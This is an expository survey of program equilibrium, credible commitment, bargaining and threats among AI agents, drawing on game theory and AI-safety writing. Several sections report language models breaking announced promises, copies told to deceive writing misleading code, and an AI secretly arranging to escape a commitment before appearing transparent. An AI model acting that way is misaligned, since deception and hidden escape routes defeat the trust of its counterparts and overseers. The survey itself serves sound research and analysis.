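FDT or a desire for revenge helps a defender deter attacks only if challengers can tell how the defender would respond. People judge one another by faces, words and past behaviour, but a computer program can read another program's code or run a copy of it. Game theorists have worked out what agents could achieve with this ability, but it is less clear to what extent existing AI systems have it.

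### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's code before choosing for its own player. Caspar Oesterheld, who researches such games, explains the idea in an interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), using a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can either take 1 for itself (defect) or give the other player 3 (cooperate).

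| A player's payoff | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| From cooperating | 3 | 0 |
| From defecting | 4 | 1 |

Players who choose directly both defect, because defecting always brings 1 more than cooperating, and each gets 1. Suppose instead that each player submits a program with the instruction "if the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise, defect".

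1. The programs compare their texts, find that they match, and cooperate. Each player gets 3.
2. If one player submits anything else, the texts no longer match, so the other player's program defects.
3. The player who made the change now gets at most 1, so neither player has a reason to make one.

Tennenholtz calls this a *program equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can gain by replacing its program while the other's stays the same.

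The players do not need to value cooperation or follow FDT. A selfish player who follows CDT can submit the copy-matching program, because the text it submits affects what the other program does. Once the programs run, the player cannot step in and defect. The program is therefore an outside constraint, like a bond or an automatic machine, except that it depends on the other side's commitment. A CDT agent that showed its code but remained free to choose would gain nothing, because the other side could see from the code that it would defect.

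In the deterrence game, only the challenger must be able to read code, because a program that retaliates against any attack works like the automatic machine.

### Why matching copies is fragile

Copy-matching fails if the two programs differ in any way. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program makes the other defect, even though comments don't affect what a program does. Oesterheld gives the example of an extra space. Two programmers who have never spoken are unlikely to write exactly the same text, even if they have the same idea.

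A program could instead carry a list of acceptable partners, but somebody would have to write it in advance. Searching the other program's code for a friendly phrase is worse. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words, and he thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

### Cooperating on the basis of a proof

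In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed a program called FairBot that bases its choice on what the other program will do, not on how its code is written. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic by which a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

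1. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If the statement is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other will cooperate. Each will then cooperate, which makes the statement true.
3. The formal system can prove step 2 from the code of the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds a proof and cooperates.

FairBots can cooperate even if their programmers used different programming languages. They also never cooperate with a program that defects against them, as long as the formal system proves only true statements. Oesterheld credits Andrew Critch with showing that a version of the argument still works when each program checks only proofs up to a certain length, if that limit is high enough.

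The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. If each program defected when it found a proof that the other would defect, and cooperated otherwise, the same theorem would lead both to defect.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets a payoff of 3 when it could have gotten 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

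### Cooperating on the basis of a simulation

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proofs are hard to find if the other program is a large neural network. Running the other program is easier, but two programs that each ran the other before choosing would never finish.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids an endless chain of simulations by having the program cooperate unconditionally a small fraction of the time. Otherwise, the program simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. If the fraction is 5 per cent and two such programs meet, each simulation has a 5 per cent chance of ending the chain. The chain contains 19 simulations on average and ends in cooperation, which each program then copies, back to the original two.

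An opponent that always defects gets 4 in the 5 per cent of cases where the program cooperates blindly and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.15. An opponent that always cooperates gets 3. With these payoffs, cooperating is better as long as the program cooperates blindly less than two thirds of the time. This assumes that the opponent cannot tell a simulation from the real game, because if it could, it would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

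Proof-based and simulation-based programs can also cooperate with each other, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows. A simple proof-based program only has to prove that if it cooperates, the other program will too. This is easy to prove about a simulation-based program that either cooperates unconditionally or simulates the other program and copies its action.

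Simulation is harder in games with more players. When a program simulates two others, each simulation can lead to nearly two more, so the process may never end. The program may also be unable to tell whether a player defected first or was punishing someone else. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. They prove that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot support every outcome that copy-matching can.

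### Readable code does not make outcomes fair

Mutual cooperation is only one of many program equilibria. Tennenholtz proved what game theorists call a folk theorem. It says that programs can make an outcome stable if the players could reach it by choosing their strategies independently and each player gets at least as much as it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that minimum is 1.

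The table shows some possible agreements between players A and B. Each player's program carries out its part of the agreement if the other's program matches it, and always defects if not.

| How often A cooperates | How often B cooperates | A gets | B gets | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 60% of the time | Always | 3.4 | 1.8 | Yes |
| One third of the time | Always | 3.67 | 1 | Yes, just |
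| Never | Always | 4 | 0 | No |
| Never | Never | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The second row is Oesterheld's example. B would prefer an equal agreement, but if it submits a program to demand one, A's program will defect every time and B will get at most 1. A's threat to defect therefore keeps an unequal agreement in place.

In the deterrence game, both peace and attack can be stable outcomes when the players can read each other's programs. The challenger may stay away from a defender that would retaliate, or it may attack whatever the defender's code says while the defender yields. If two such players are dividing 100 and get nothing without a deal, every possible division is stable.

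Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, proved a more general result for two-player games. It covers any kind of conditional commitment and leaves each player free not to commit. In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, or a tough one, who never cooperates. Both spouses do best to hire flexible lawyers, although each would otherwise have been aggressive.

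Their theorem also covers outcomes that require taking turns or tossing a coin. In another example, each side gets 2 if both fight. If only one gives way, that side gets nothing and the other gets 10. They can average 5 each by letting chance decide who gives way. Each side picks a random number, and the two numbers together determine who gives way, so neither side can rig the result alone.

Carelessly written conditional commitments can contradict each other. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both adverts, since each would have to be lower than the other. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring each commitment to specify a definite response to every commitment the other side might make, rather than to what the other side ends up doing.

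A stable agreement that suits both parties can still hurt other people. If every shop promises to match its competitors' prices, none can gain customers by charging less, so all of them can charge what a monopolist would. The shops can cooperate more easily at their customers' expense when they can read each other's commitments.

### Revealing secrets only to a safe partner

In the cases so far, each side has known what the other stood to gain or lose. Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, consider agents with private information. In their main example, one country offers to divide a territory with another without knowing whether the other's army is strong or weak. The second country will fight if the offer is too low.

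Suppose the territory is worth 100, each side loses 10 by fighting, and the second country would win 70 per cent of the time with a strong army and 30 per cent with a weak one. The second country can expect 60 from war if its army is strong and 20 if it is weak. If the first country thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the army is weak, it expects 68 from offering 20 and only 40 from offering 60. It therefore offers 20, and if the army turns out to be strong, they fight. The first country can then expect only 20 from a war that it could have avoided by offering 60 and keeping 40.

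The second country could invite inspectors to confirm its strength, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which the first country could then attack. The second country may therefore refuse the inspection even though it would prevent a war.

With readable commitments, the second country's program could reveal its secrets only to a program that is bound to make an acceptable offer and leave the weak point alone. It would reveal nothing to any other program and would punish it. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support every efficient outcome in which each side expects at least as much as it could secure while being punished. They also adapt Oesterheld's simulation method so that the programs need not be exact copies. They acknowledge that current systems lack these abilities.

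### Whether real AI systems can be this transparent

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* notes that full mutual transparency is rare in practice. Oesterheld observes that firms have good reason to hide how their trading programs work, because a competitor could exploit them. Auctioneers publish the rules their programs use to choose a winner, but bidders need not reveal how their own programs bid. Governments are partly transparent because others can read their laws. A rule against negotiating with terrorists, for example, works somewhat like a line of code.

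In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä surveys ways advanced AI systems might make their commitments credible to one another. Early writers on AI safety often assumed that such systems would have compact designs that others could inspect. Leskelä doubts this, because developers now make progress mainly by training large systems rather than by understanding how intelligence works. The resulting systems may be as hard to interpret as human brains. Biologists still cannot fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons, even though they know how those neurons are connected.

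AI systems might find it harder than people do to judge one another's honesty. Humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to living together, while developers may train AI systems in very different ways. A system could also secretly arrange a way to escape its commitment and then redesign itself to be readable, and inspecting the redesigned system would not reveal the arrangement.

Alternatively, several parties could together build a shared arbitrator, a much more powerful system that checks each party's commitments. The arbitrator would not have to punish anyone, so parties might accept it even if they disagreed about the rules. But running it could take more resources than the agreements were worth, and even the arbitrator might not understand a large neural network. It would probably have to rely partly on the network's history and on small inconsistencies in how the network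 behaves.

Networks of trust might require fewer resources. If A can verify B because they share components, and B trusts C because of their past dealings, B can vouch for each to the other. But these links depend on how the systems came about, and B might have its own reasons to mislead A. Leskelä considers the idea a rough sketch of what AI systems might work out for themselves.

Leskelä concludes that promises will often be easier to verify than threats. Most of the methods she considers require the other side's help, and someone facing a threat has little reason to help make it believable. Nor could a kidnapper make a threat credible by signing a legally enforceable contract to kill the hostages. Refusing to help protects a target less when it can see the threat without doing anything, as when a system's code is already public. Leskelä also makes an exception for simple automatic devices,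 which are well suited to destruction but too crude for most trade agreements.

#### Blockchains and cryptography

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. Anyone can read the contract, and it runs as written. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) notes that contracts on the Ethereum blockchain can examine one another, as Tennenholtz's programs do. If the defender put its bond of 25 into such a contract, there would be no bondholder to bribe. But the contract controls only what is on the blockchain, and someone trustworthy has to report whether an attack took place.

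Cryptography can also show that an agent has not changed its program. The agent publishes a digital fingerprint of the program in advance, and others later check the program against it. However, the agent could still ignore the program when it acts.

### Language models that write and read strategies

One way around the opacity of neural networks is to have them write short programs that act on their behalf. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read such programs. The models had to predict whether each of 239 human-written strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

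The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and descriptive names for the strategies, and 84 per cent of the time when they replaced every name in the code with meaningless text. Models in general did worse on strategies that made random choices.

If the seller in the promise game were right 88 per cent of the time about both buyers who would pay and buyers who would cheat, a policy of paying would be worth 17.6 to the buyer, on average, and a policy of cheating would be worth 6. But the strategies in this test were not written to fool a language model, so the seller might be less accurate against a dishonest buyer who was trying to fool it.

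The researchers then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some copies only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Each pair met ten times, and each copy could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The programs played either a ten-round prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player.

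Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code designed mainly to mislead, but they did not substantially outperform their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to calculate which types of agent would spread if successful ones became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, all-honest and all-deceptive populations were both stable. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over.

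Readable code may explain little of the cooperation. The programs examined their opponents' code much less after the first meeting. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler over time and came to resemble tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. That strategy works because the game has several rounds, and it does not require reading any code. The experiment also guaranteed that the submitted program would make the moves, whereas an AI system dealing with a stranger would have to prove that it could not override its program.

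### Whether language models keep their word

Two experiments tested whether language models do what they have publicly announced when nothing forces them to. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models played six games once each, in groups of three to five. They departed from their announced action in 56.6 per cent of cases. In games with only two options, they did so more than 70 per cent of the time when they could gain from it.

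This does not show that the models would break promises they had chosen themselves, because the researchers assigned the announcements to give every model the same opportunities. Most of the models usually gave no sign in their written reasoning that they knew they were breaking a promise.

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models made their own announcements. Groups of five copies of the same model played each game for ten rounds. In every round, each copy wrote a private plan, announced an action, saw the others' announcements, and then acted. The table gives some of the lowest and highest rates at which the models acted differently from what they had announced.

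| Game | Model | Announcements broken |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest Link (the lowest effort sets everyone's reward) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% |
| Weakest Link | GPT-5.2 | 15.3% |
| Tragedy of the Commons (overfishing ruins a lake) | Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma (one player must pay or all lose) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.9% |
| Diner's Dilemma (players split a restaurant bill) | GPT-5.2 | 96.7% |
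| Diner's Dilemma | Llama-4-Maverick | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar (going out is fun only if most stay home) | Llama-4-Maverick | 98.6% |

A model's record in one game was therefore a poor guide to its behavior in another. Breaking an announcement was also not always selfish. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agents announced that they would order expensive meals but then ordered cheap ones, which left them all better off than the GPT agents, who ordered expensive meals.

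Some models became more reliable with experience. The Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, 6 per cent in the second, and between 12 and 28 per cent after that. The GPT agents became less reliable in the Volunteer's Dilemma, breaking 10 per cent of their announcements at first and more than 30 per cent by the fifth round.

These results bear on Leskelä's doubts, because a model's written plan is one of the few parts of its decision-making that others can easily read. In the games with the most broken announcements, the private plans described more than 90 per cent of the breaches in advance, so anyone who read them could have predicted those breaches. But the plans revealed only 4.5 per cent of GPT-5.2's breaches in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces the decision. A model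 might also write different plans if it knew its opponents could read them.

In groups that mixed different models, some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as empty talk. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. An agent that keeps its word can therefore earn less than one that does not, even when both have seen how the other behaves.

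None of this measures whether models carry out threats, because the models' announcements of what they would do were not conditional on another player refusing to comply. An experiment on surrogate goals does involve threats, but it tests how language models respond to them.

### Promises that developers make to AI systems

A developer might promise to preserve a copy of an AI system, or to give weight to its wishes, if the system honestly reports its own faults. The system is then in the seller's position in the promise game, because it has to act first. The developer can usually check the system's behaviour much better than the system can check the developer's intentions. The system may not remember whether the developer kept earlier promises, it cannot normally go to court, and the offer may be part of a test. The developer could also train the system to be trusting, so the system's trust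 would be weak evidence that the promise was sincere. Publishing the promise would let outsiders complain if the developer broke it, and depositing money with an independent body would give the developer something to lose. But the system would still need a reliable way to learn that these arrangements existed, and most of what it knows about them may come from the developer.

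## What happens when both sides can commit

A side that visibly binds itself to demand 80 out of 100 gets 80 from an opponent that is still free to accept 20. But the opponent may be able to bind itself too. Suppose each side must decide whether to commit to 80 before it knows what the other has done, and two uncommitted sides split the money equally. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

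| | B stays flexible | B commits to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| A commits to 80 | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

If the other side commits with probability p, committing is worth 80(1 - p) and staying flexible is worth 50(1 - p) + 20p, so committing is better when p is below 0.6. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one side commits and the other gives way, but the game doesn't determine which side commits. In the third, each side commits with probability 0.6. Each side then expects 32, compared with 50 if neither could commit, and bargaining fails 36 per cent of the time.

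Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

The result is worse if the sides can choose how much to demand. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) considers two sides that bargain once and must pay a small cost to commit. Neither side should ever commit to demanding less than the whole sum. A side does better to demand 100 four times in five and otherwise stay flexible than to demand 80 every time, because mixing brings 90 on average against a flexible opponent and does no worse against a committed one. If committing costs 1, each side demands everything 98 per cent of the time in the equilibrium where both randomise. Bargaining then fails 96 per cent of the time, and each side expects a payoff of 1.

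Pei finds a more hopeful result when the same two sides divide a new sum in every period and each deal sets a precedent for the next. If both stay flexible, they repeat their last division, so a side that gives way once may have to accept the same bad terms for a long time. Pei proves that when both sides are patient and committing reduces their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both commit to an equal share in almost every period, but wasteful equilibria also exist.

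Commitments may also wear off. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) model two sides that begin with incompatible demands and wait until one side's commitment lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the eventual deal. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* extends the analysis to larger groups. If everyone has to agree, there is always an equilibrium that wastes some of the gains, but under majority rule there is none. A likely reason is that a majority can leave out anyone who demands too much.

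### The race to commit first

If the sides can commit at different times, each will want to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this incentive could push AI systems into disastrous commitments. He considers agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences, regardless of how the situation arose. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats.

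Which agent is first, in this sense, depends on how much each has learned or worked out about the other when it commits, not on when it commits. If B works out that A will be committed to 80, B has reason to settle for 20. If B had committed without thinking about A, it would not have had that choice, and A might have worked that out and given way. Each agent therefore has an incentive to commit before thinking much, although both would be better off if they thought first.

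Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each program themselves to punish bullies but define bullying slightly differently. The first judges fairness by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got, and the second uses Nash's solution. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of a resource, and the second system has no use for more than 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first system 66.7 and the second 33.3, two thirds of the most each could have used. Nash's solution gives each of them 50. If the first system demands 66.7 and the second treats any demand above 50 as bullying, they end up at war, even though each meant only to protect itself.

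Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo argues that this may not hold for AI systems, because a program can bind itself far more firmly than a person can, simply by altering its code. To illustrate the human limit, he describes a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, though she could not have carried out the threat. AI systems may also find it easier to make their commitments credible, and some may be so powerful that nobody can retaliate against them.

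People may also have reason to hand such decisions over to AI systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that an AI agent's commitment may be credible only if no human can cancel it. A company or government that wants its demands believed would then have an incentive to give up the power to cancel, and so would its rivals.

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. He argued that a sound agent would respond so that the opponent gained nothing by committing, however early it did so. Kokotajlo agreed that agents worth calling rational would probably manage this, but he was not confident that the first powerful AI systems would be that rational. Their designers might build them on standard game theory, or the systems might pick up bad habits early. Such a system might make commitments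 before it could improve its reasoning.

Wei Dai was less sure that a solution exists even in theory. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one game, and Dai did not see how to turn this into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky granted that he could not derive a solution from first principles.

Another approach is to change which commitments agents can make. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), learning agents propose joint plans, and a plan binds them only if every agent accepts it. If anyone declines, they all choose freely. Agents can't gain by committing first, because none can bind itself alone. But this also rules out deterrence, since a challenger would never accept a plan that binds the defender to retaliate. The method relies on the environment to enforce the plans and to prevent any other kind of commitment.

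### Refusing unfair demands some of the time

Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* explains and extends Yudkowsky's method of accepting unfair demands at random, just rarely enough that the other side does better by asking for a fair share. If 50 is fair and the other side demands 80, it gets 80q on average when the agent accepts with probability q. This is less than 50 if q is below 62.5 per cent. In general, the agent accepts a demand D with a probability slightly below F/D, where F is the fair share.

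| Other side's demand | Chance of acceptance | Other side's average payoff | Agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | Just under 83.3% | Just under 50 | About 33.3 |
| 80 | Just under 62.5% | Just under 50 | About 12.5 |
| 90 | Just under 55.6% | Just under 50 | About 5.6 |
| 100 | Just under 50% | Just under 50 | 0 |

The agent lowers its chance of acceptance a little further as the demand grows, so that the other side always does best by asking for 50. If the other side demands 80 anyway, perhaps by mistake, the agent gets 12.5 on average, compared with 20 if it gave in and nothing if it refused outright. The two sides together lose 37.5 on average.

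A commenter on Samin's post suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share on offer. This rule also makes an equal split the other side's best proposal, but it wastes much more. The agent would accept 20 out of 100 only one time in five, and would turn down even a fair offer half the time.

Refusals can be much rarer when they hurt the side making the demand. In Samin's version of Chicken, a driver gets 5 if only the other swerves, both lose 100 in a crash, and the fair payoff is 2. If one driver swerves about 97 per cent of the time, the other averages less than 2 by refusing to swerve. The same applies to mechanical blackmail, where the blackmailer stands to gain $1,000 or lose $1,000,000. A victim who refuses slightly more often than one time in 1,001 makes the threat unprofitable. If a demand comes anyway, the victim expects to lose about $2,000, whereas a policy of always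 refusing would cost $1,000,000. But the blackmailer has to know the victim's odds of refusing and weigh them, and one who acts whenever payment is likely would not be deterred.

#### Different ideas of fairness

Randomised refusal would help Kokotajlo's two AI systems. If the second thinks 50 is fair and the first demands 66.7, the second accepts slightly less than 75 per cent of the time, so they fail to agree in about a quarter of cases instead of going to war every time. The first gets just under 50 on average and the second about 25. They lose more when their ideas of fairness are further apart.

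Such losses would shrink if each side adjusted its standard of fairness after repeated refusals. But adjusting would give others a reason to be stubborn. Samin therefore thinks an agent dealing with strangers should probably not adjust its standard, and certainly not towards an unequal one. A commenter worried that real negotiations involve so many issues that agents with fixed standards might fail to agree almost as often as agents that never give in.

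Repeated offers cause a further difficulty. If the other side can demand 90 and, when refused, ask for 50, the other side gets 90 five times in nine and 50 otherwise, or about 72 on average. Samin proposes rejecting any offer the other side might still improve and randomising only over the final one. The commenters pointed out that people sometimes have honest reasons to return with a better offer, such as when their alternative falls through. Nobody in the discussion had a rule that allowed for this without being open to exploitation.

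### Opponents who do not adapt

Randomised refusal deters demands only if the other side chooses its demand based on the agent's policy. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, asks why anyone should expect this. The agent refuses to adapt its policy to the other side's demand, to avoid exploitation. The other side may reason the same way and commit to 80 because it expects most agents to give in to an irrevocable demand.

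| Response to a demand for 80 | Average payoff if the other side adapts | Average payoff if it demands 80 regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 20 | 20 |
| Accept just under 62.5% of the time | 50 | 12.5 |
| Always refuse | 50 | 0 |

If a share u of opponents demand 80 regardless of the agent's policy, randomised refusal is worth 50 - 37.5u. With these payoffs, it is better than always accepting unless more than 80 per cent of opponents are unresponsive. If the agent also lost 100 in a breakdown, its expected payoff against an unresponsive opponent would be -25, and the threshold would fall to 40 per cent.

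Randomised refusal is a weak deterrent, because someone who demands 80 does only slightly worse on average than someone who asks for 50. If even a few agents always give in, and the opponent cannot tell them apart from the others, demanding 80 becomes the better choice. When one agent in ten always gives in, the rest must lower their chance of acceptance from 62.5 per cent to about 58 per cent to deter the demand. When more than 62.5 per cent always give in, the others cannot deter it even by always refusing.

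DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will usually avoid catastrophic conflict, since more kinds of agent will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. But he objects to treating this as guaranteed, because AI systems may have to bargain over high stakes before they are especially good at it, and they may have learned from dealing with very different opponents.

In an earlier proposal by Yudkowsky, an agent that cannot get its fair outcome offers a series of compromises, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. The two sides should end up at a deal that is wasteful but better than war, and neither gains by claiming that more is fair. DiGiovanni describes an AI system that would refuse to take part in such a procedure. It expects its opponent to back down if the alternative is war, and fears that a way to avoid war would lead the opponent to ask for more. The opponent could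 promise not to ask for more than it would have without the procedure, but it would have to prove what it would have done in that hypothetical case.

### Threats, deterrents and fair demands

An agent that refuses threats needs to distinguish them from warnings. A bank that says it will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage is only giving a warning, because it would rather have the house than an unpaid loan. Samin and his commenters agree that ignoring such a warning would be a mistake. They distinguish the two by asking whether the other side would act the same way if it had no hope of influencing anyone.

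This test gives an awkward result in the deterrence game. The challenger attacks for what it can take, whereas the defender plans to retaliate only to influence the challenger. By this test, the defender is the one making a threat, and a challenger that ignores threats should attack.

The payoffs do not show who is entitled to what. Most people would say that the defender is entitled to protect what it has, but the same table could describe a bank robber who will blow up the money and injure everyone, himself included, if the police come in. Whether his plan is a deterrent or extortion depends on whose money it is.

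An FDT agent needs to work out only whether its own policy would change the other side's plan, without classifying that plan. This does not tell two such agents what to do when they meet. The defender has reason to adopt a policy of retaliating if the challenger will adapt to it, and the challenger has reason to adopt a policy of attacking regardless if the defender will adapt to it. If each expects the other to adapt, the challenger attacks, the defender retaliates, and they end with -100 and -20. Preferences alone therefore do not seem enough to distinguish deterrents from extortion. The agents also need a shared starting point, such as a rule about property or what each would have had if they had never met.

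The starting point also affects which divisions count as fair. An equal split is fair only if both sides had a claim to what is being divided in the first place. A merchant who agreed to an equal split with every robber she met would have an eighth of her silk left after three robbers.

Samin accepts some surprising consequences of the test. He thinks punishments that exist only to deter crime would not work on smarter agents, though locking up people who would commit more crimes could still make sense. A commenter replied that the state would still have reason to punish one offender to discourage others.

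Threats can also be disguised as natural obstacles. A driver should swerve to avoid a natural boulder rolling down a hill. Samin says an agent should not give way to a "boulder" that someone made to force people to swerve, even if the boulder can no longer respond to anything. A commenter pointed out that agents would then gain by making themselves look like natural boulders. An agent deciding whether to swerve therefore has to judge why the obstacle is there, and it will sometimes be wrong.

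*Factors of extortion scenarios* draws a more practical distinction, based on what happens afterwards. Giving in to extortion encourages others to try it, whereas a successful bargain does not encourage anyone to do harm. This fits the clear cases, but the two sides in the deterrence game could still disagree, because the defender can argue that yielding would invite more attacks and the challenger that backing off would invite more threats.

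### Bargaining solutions that reward threats

Some of the best-known solutions in bargaining theory count threats in the threatener's favour, so they do not supply the missing standard of fairness. In Nash's 1953 theory, each side first chooses what it will do if talks fail, knowing that these threats will determine the disagreement point. When the sides can transfer payoffs to each other, each gets half the total plus half the amount by which its payoff under the threats exceeds the other's. This produces the 65-35 split in the earlier example, where one side would lose 10 if talks failed and the other would lose 40.

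Later theorists call this division the CoCo value, short for cooperative-competitive. Diffractor points out in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that the CoCo value rewards people for inventing worse ways to hurt each other. If one side finds a costless way to do harm that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, it can demand $500 for not using it, without having to carry out the threat.

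Diffractor traces the problem to the assumption that having more options should never leave a side with less. In Chicken, a sensible driver would swerve for a car that came without a steering wheel. If that car had a steering wheel, the sensible driver could fairly ask its driver to swerve some of the time. Similarly, someone can pay a person who cannot avoid doing harm without being committed to paying a person who could easily avoid it.

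Diffractor therefore proposes that each side's fallback should be its best response to the other's fallback if talks fail. The side that would lose 10 to hurt the other would then have no reason to do so. The disagreement point returns to 0 for both, and they split 100 equally. Diffractor admits that there are often many such fallback points and no agreed way to choose among them, and that the idea is hard to extend to more than two sides.

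A commenter objected that an agent following FDT can choose to carry out a costly threat if bargaining fails, so the rule excludes threats that such an agent would really make. The commenter also noticed that the rule, while discouraging threats by agents with ordinary preferences, gives agents a reason to make themselves spiteful before they bargain. If the first side came to value hurting the other at more than 10, carrying out the threat would be its best response when talks failed, and its share would rise to at least 65 again. The commenter did not think this a very strong objection, since agents may also gain by misreporting their preferences under the original rule.

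### Why updatelessness does not settle the matter

Some people expect highly intelligent agents to avoid these problems by being updateless, which means sticking to the policy that looked best at the outset. Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that this could make the problems worse.

Suppose two updateless agents are dividing 100, and each initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other will commit to demanding 80. Each expects 56 from committing and 41 from staying flexible, so both commit and get nothing. Either could have avoided the breakdown by letting its choice depend on what the other would do. But an agent known to choose that way gives others a reason to commit against it.

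Soto describes this as a trade-off between learning and being hard to manipulate. An agent cannot escape it by learning everything first and then deciding what to ignore. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can still influence the decision. If it doesn't, the agent had to decide in advance, when it knew less.

Two FDT agents that know they reason identically avoid the problem, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma with a twin. Neither commits, so each gets 50. Strangers cannot assume this. DiGiovanni notes that even two agents with the same decision theory may start with different beliefs and model the situation differently. In that case they again face a game of Chicken in which both must choose at once.

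Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because it responds to each discovery as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the past self still had to decide which discoveries should affect the agent's behaviour, and may have decided badly. In a commitment race, it may have made that decision after very little thought.

Another commenter suggested that agents should learn freely from their own reasoning and be updateless only about what they observe, so that they would never have a reason to stop thinking. Soto answered that some agents might not accept this limit, since they could gain by committing before they had thought about their opponents. A third commenter thought an agent should respond to a committed opponent by refusing to swerve just often enough to make the opponent regret its commitment. Soto asked why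 the opponent would adopt the agent's idea of fairness when it could instead punish anyone whose idea differed too much from its own.

Greater intelligence may not remove the difficulty. A Go player who improves will find it easier to beat a human, but not a copy of itself. Soto argues that more capable agents will similarly find better ways both to cooperate and to take advantage of one another. He thought it less than 50 per cent likely that most superintelligent systems would easily avoid commitment races, but allowed that practical measures might greatly reduce the problem.

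#### Reconsidering a commitment made in ignorance

An agent that commits early may not have thought of some important possibilities. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, propose that when the agent thinks of a new possibility, it should ask what probability it ought to have assigned it at the start, then follow the policy that would have been best given that probability.

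They illustrate this with a game of Chicken in which Alice faces a driver who can predict her perfectly. She loses 1 if she swerves and he does not, and 10 if they crash. At first she plans never to swerve, because she expects him to foresee this and give way. Then she sees him coming straight at her and realizes he may be "crazy", meaning that he never swerves whatever she does.

| Alice's policy | Against a normal driver | Against a crazy driver |
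|---|---|---|
| Never swerve | He swerves, and she loses 0 | They crash, and she loses 10 |
| Swerve if he seems crazy | He drives straight on, and she loses 1 | She swerves and loses 1 |

If Alice decides that she should have given crazy drivers a probability above 10 per cent, the second policy is better and she swerves. But a normal driver can foresee this and drive straight at her to make her decide this. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, no policy can be both the best by the agent's revised starting beliefs and safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the first property, because an agent that cared only about avoiding exploitation would crash into every crazy driver it met.

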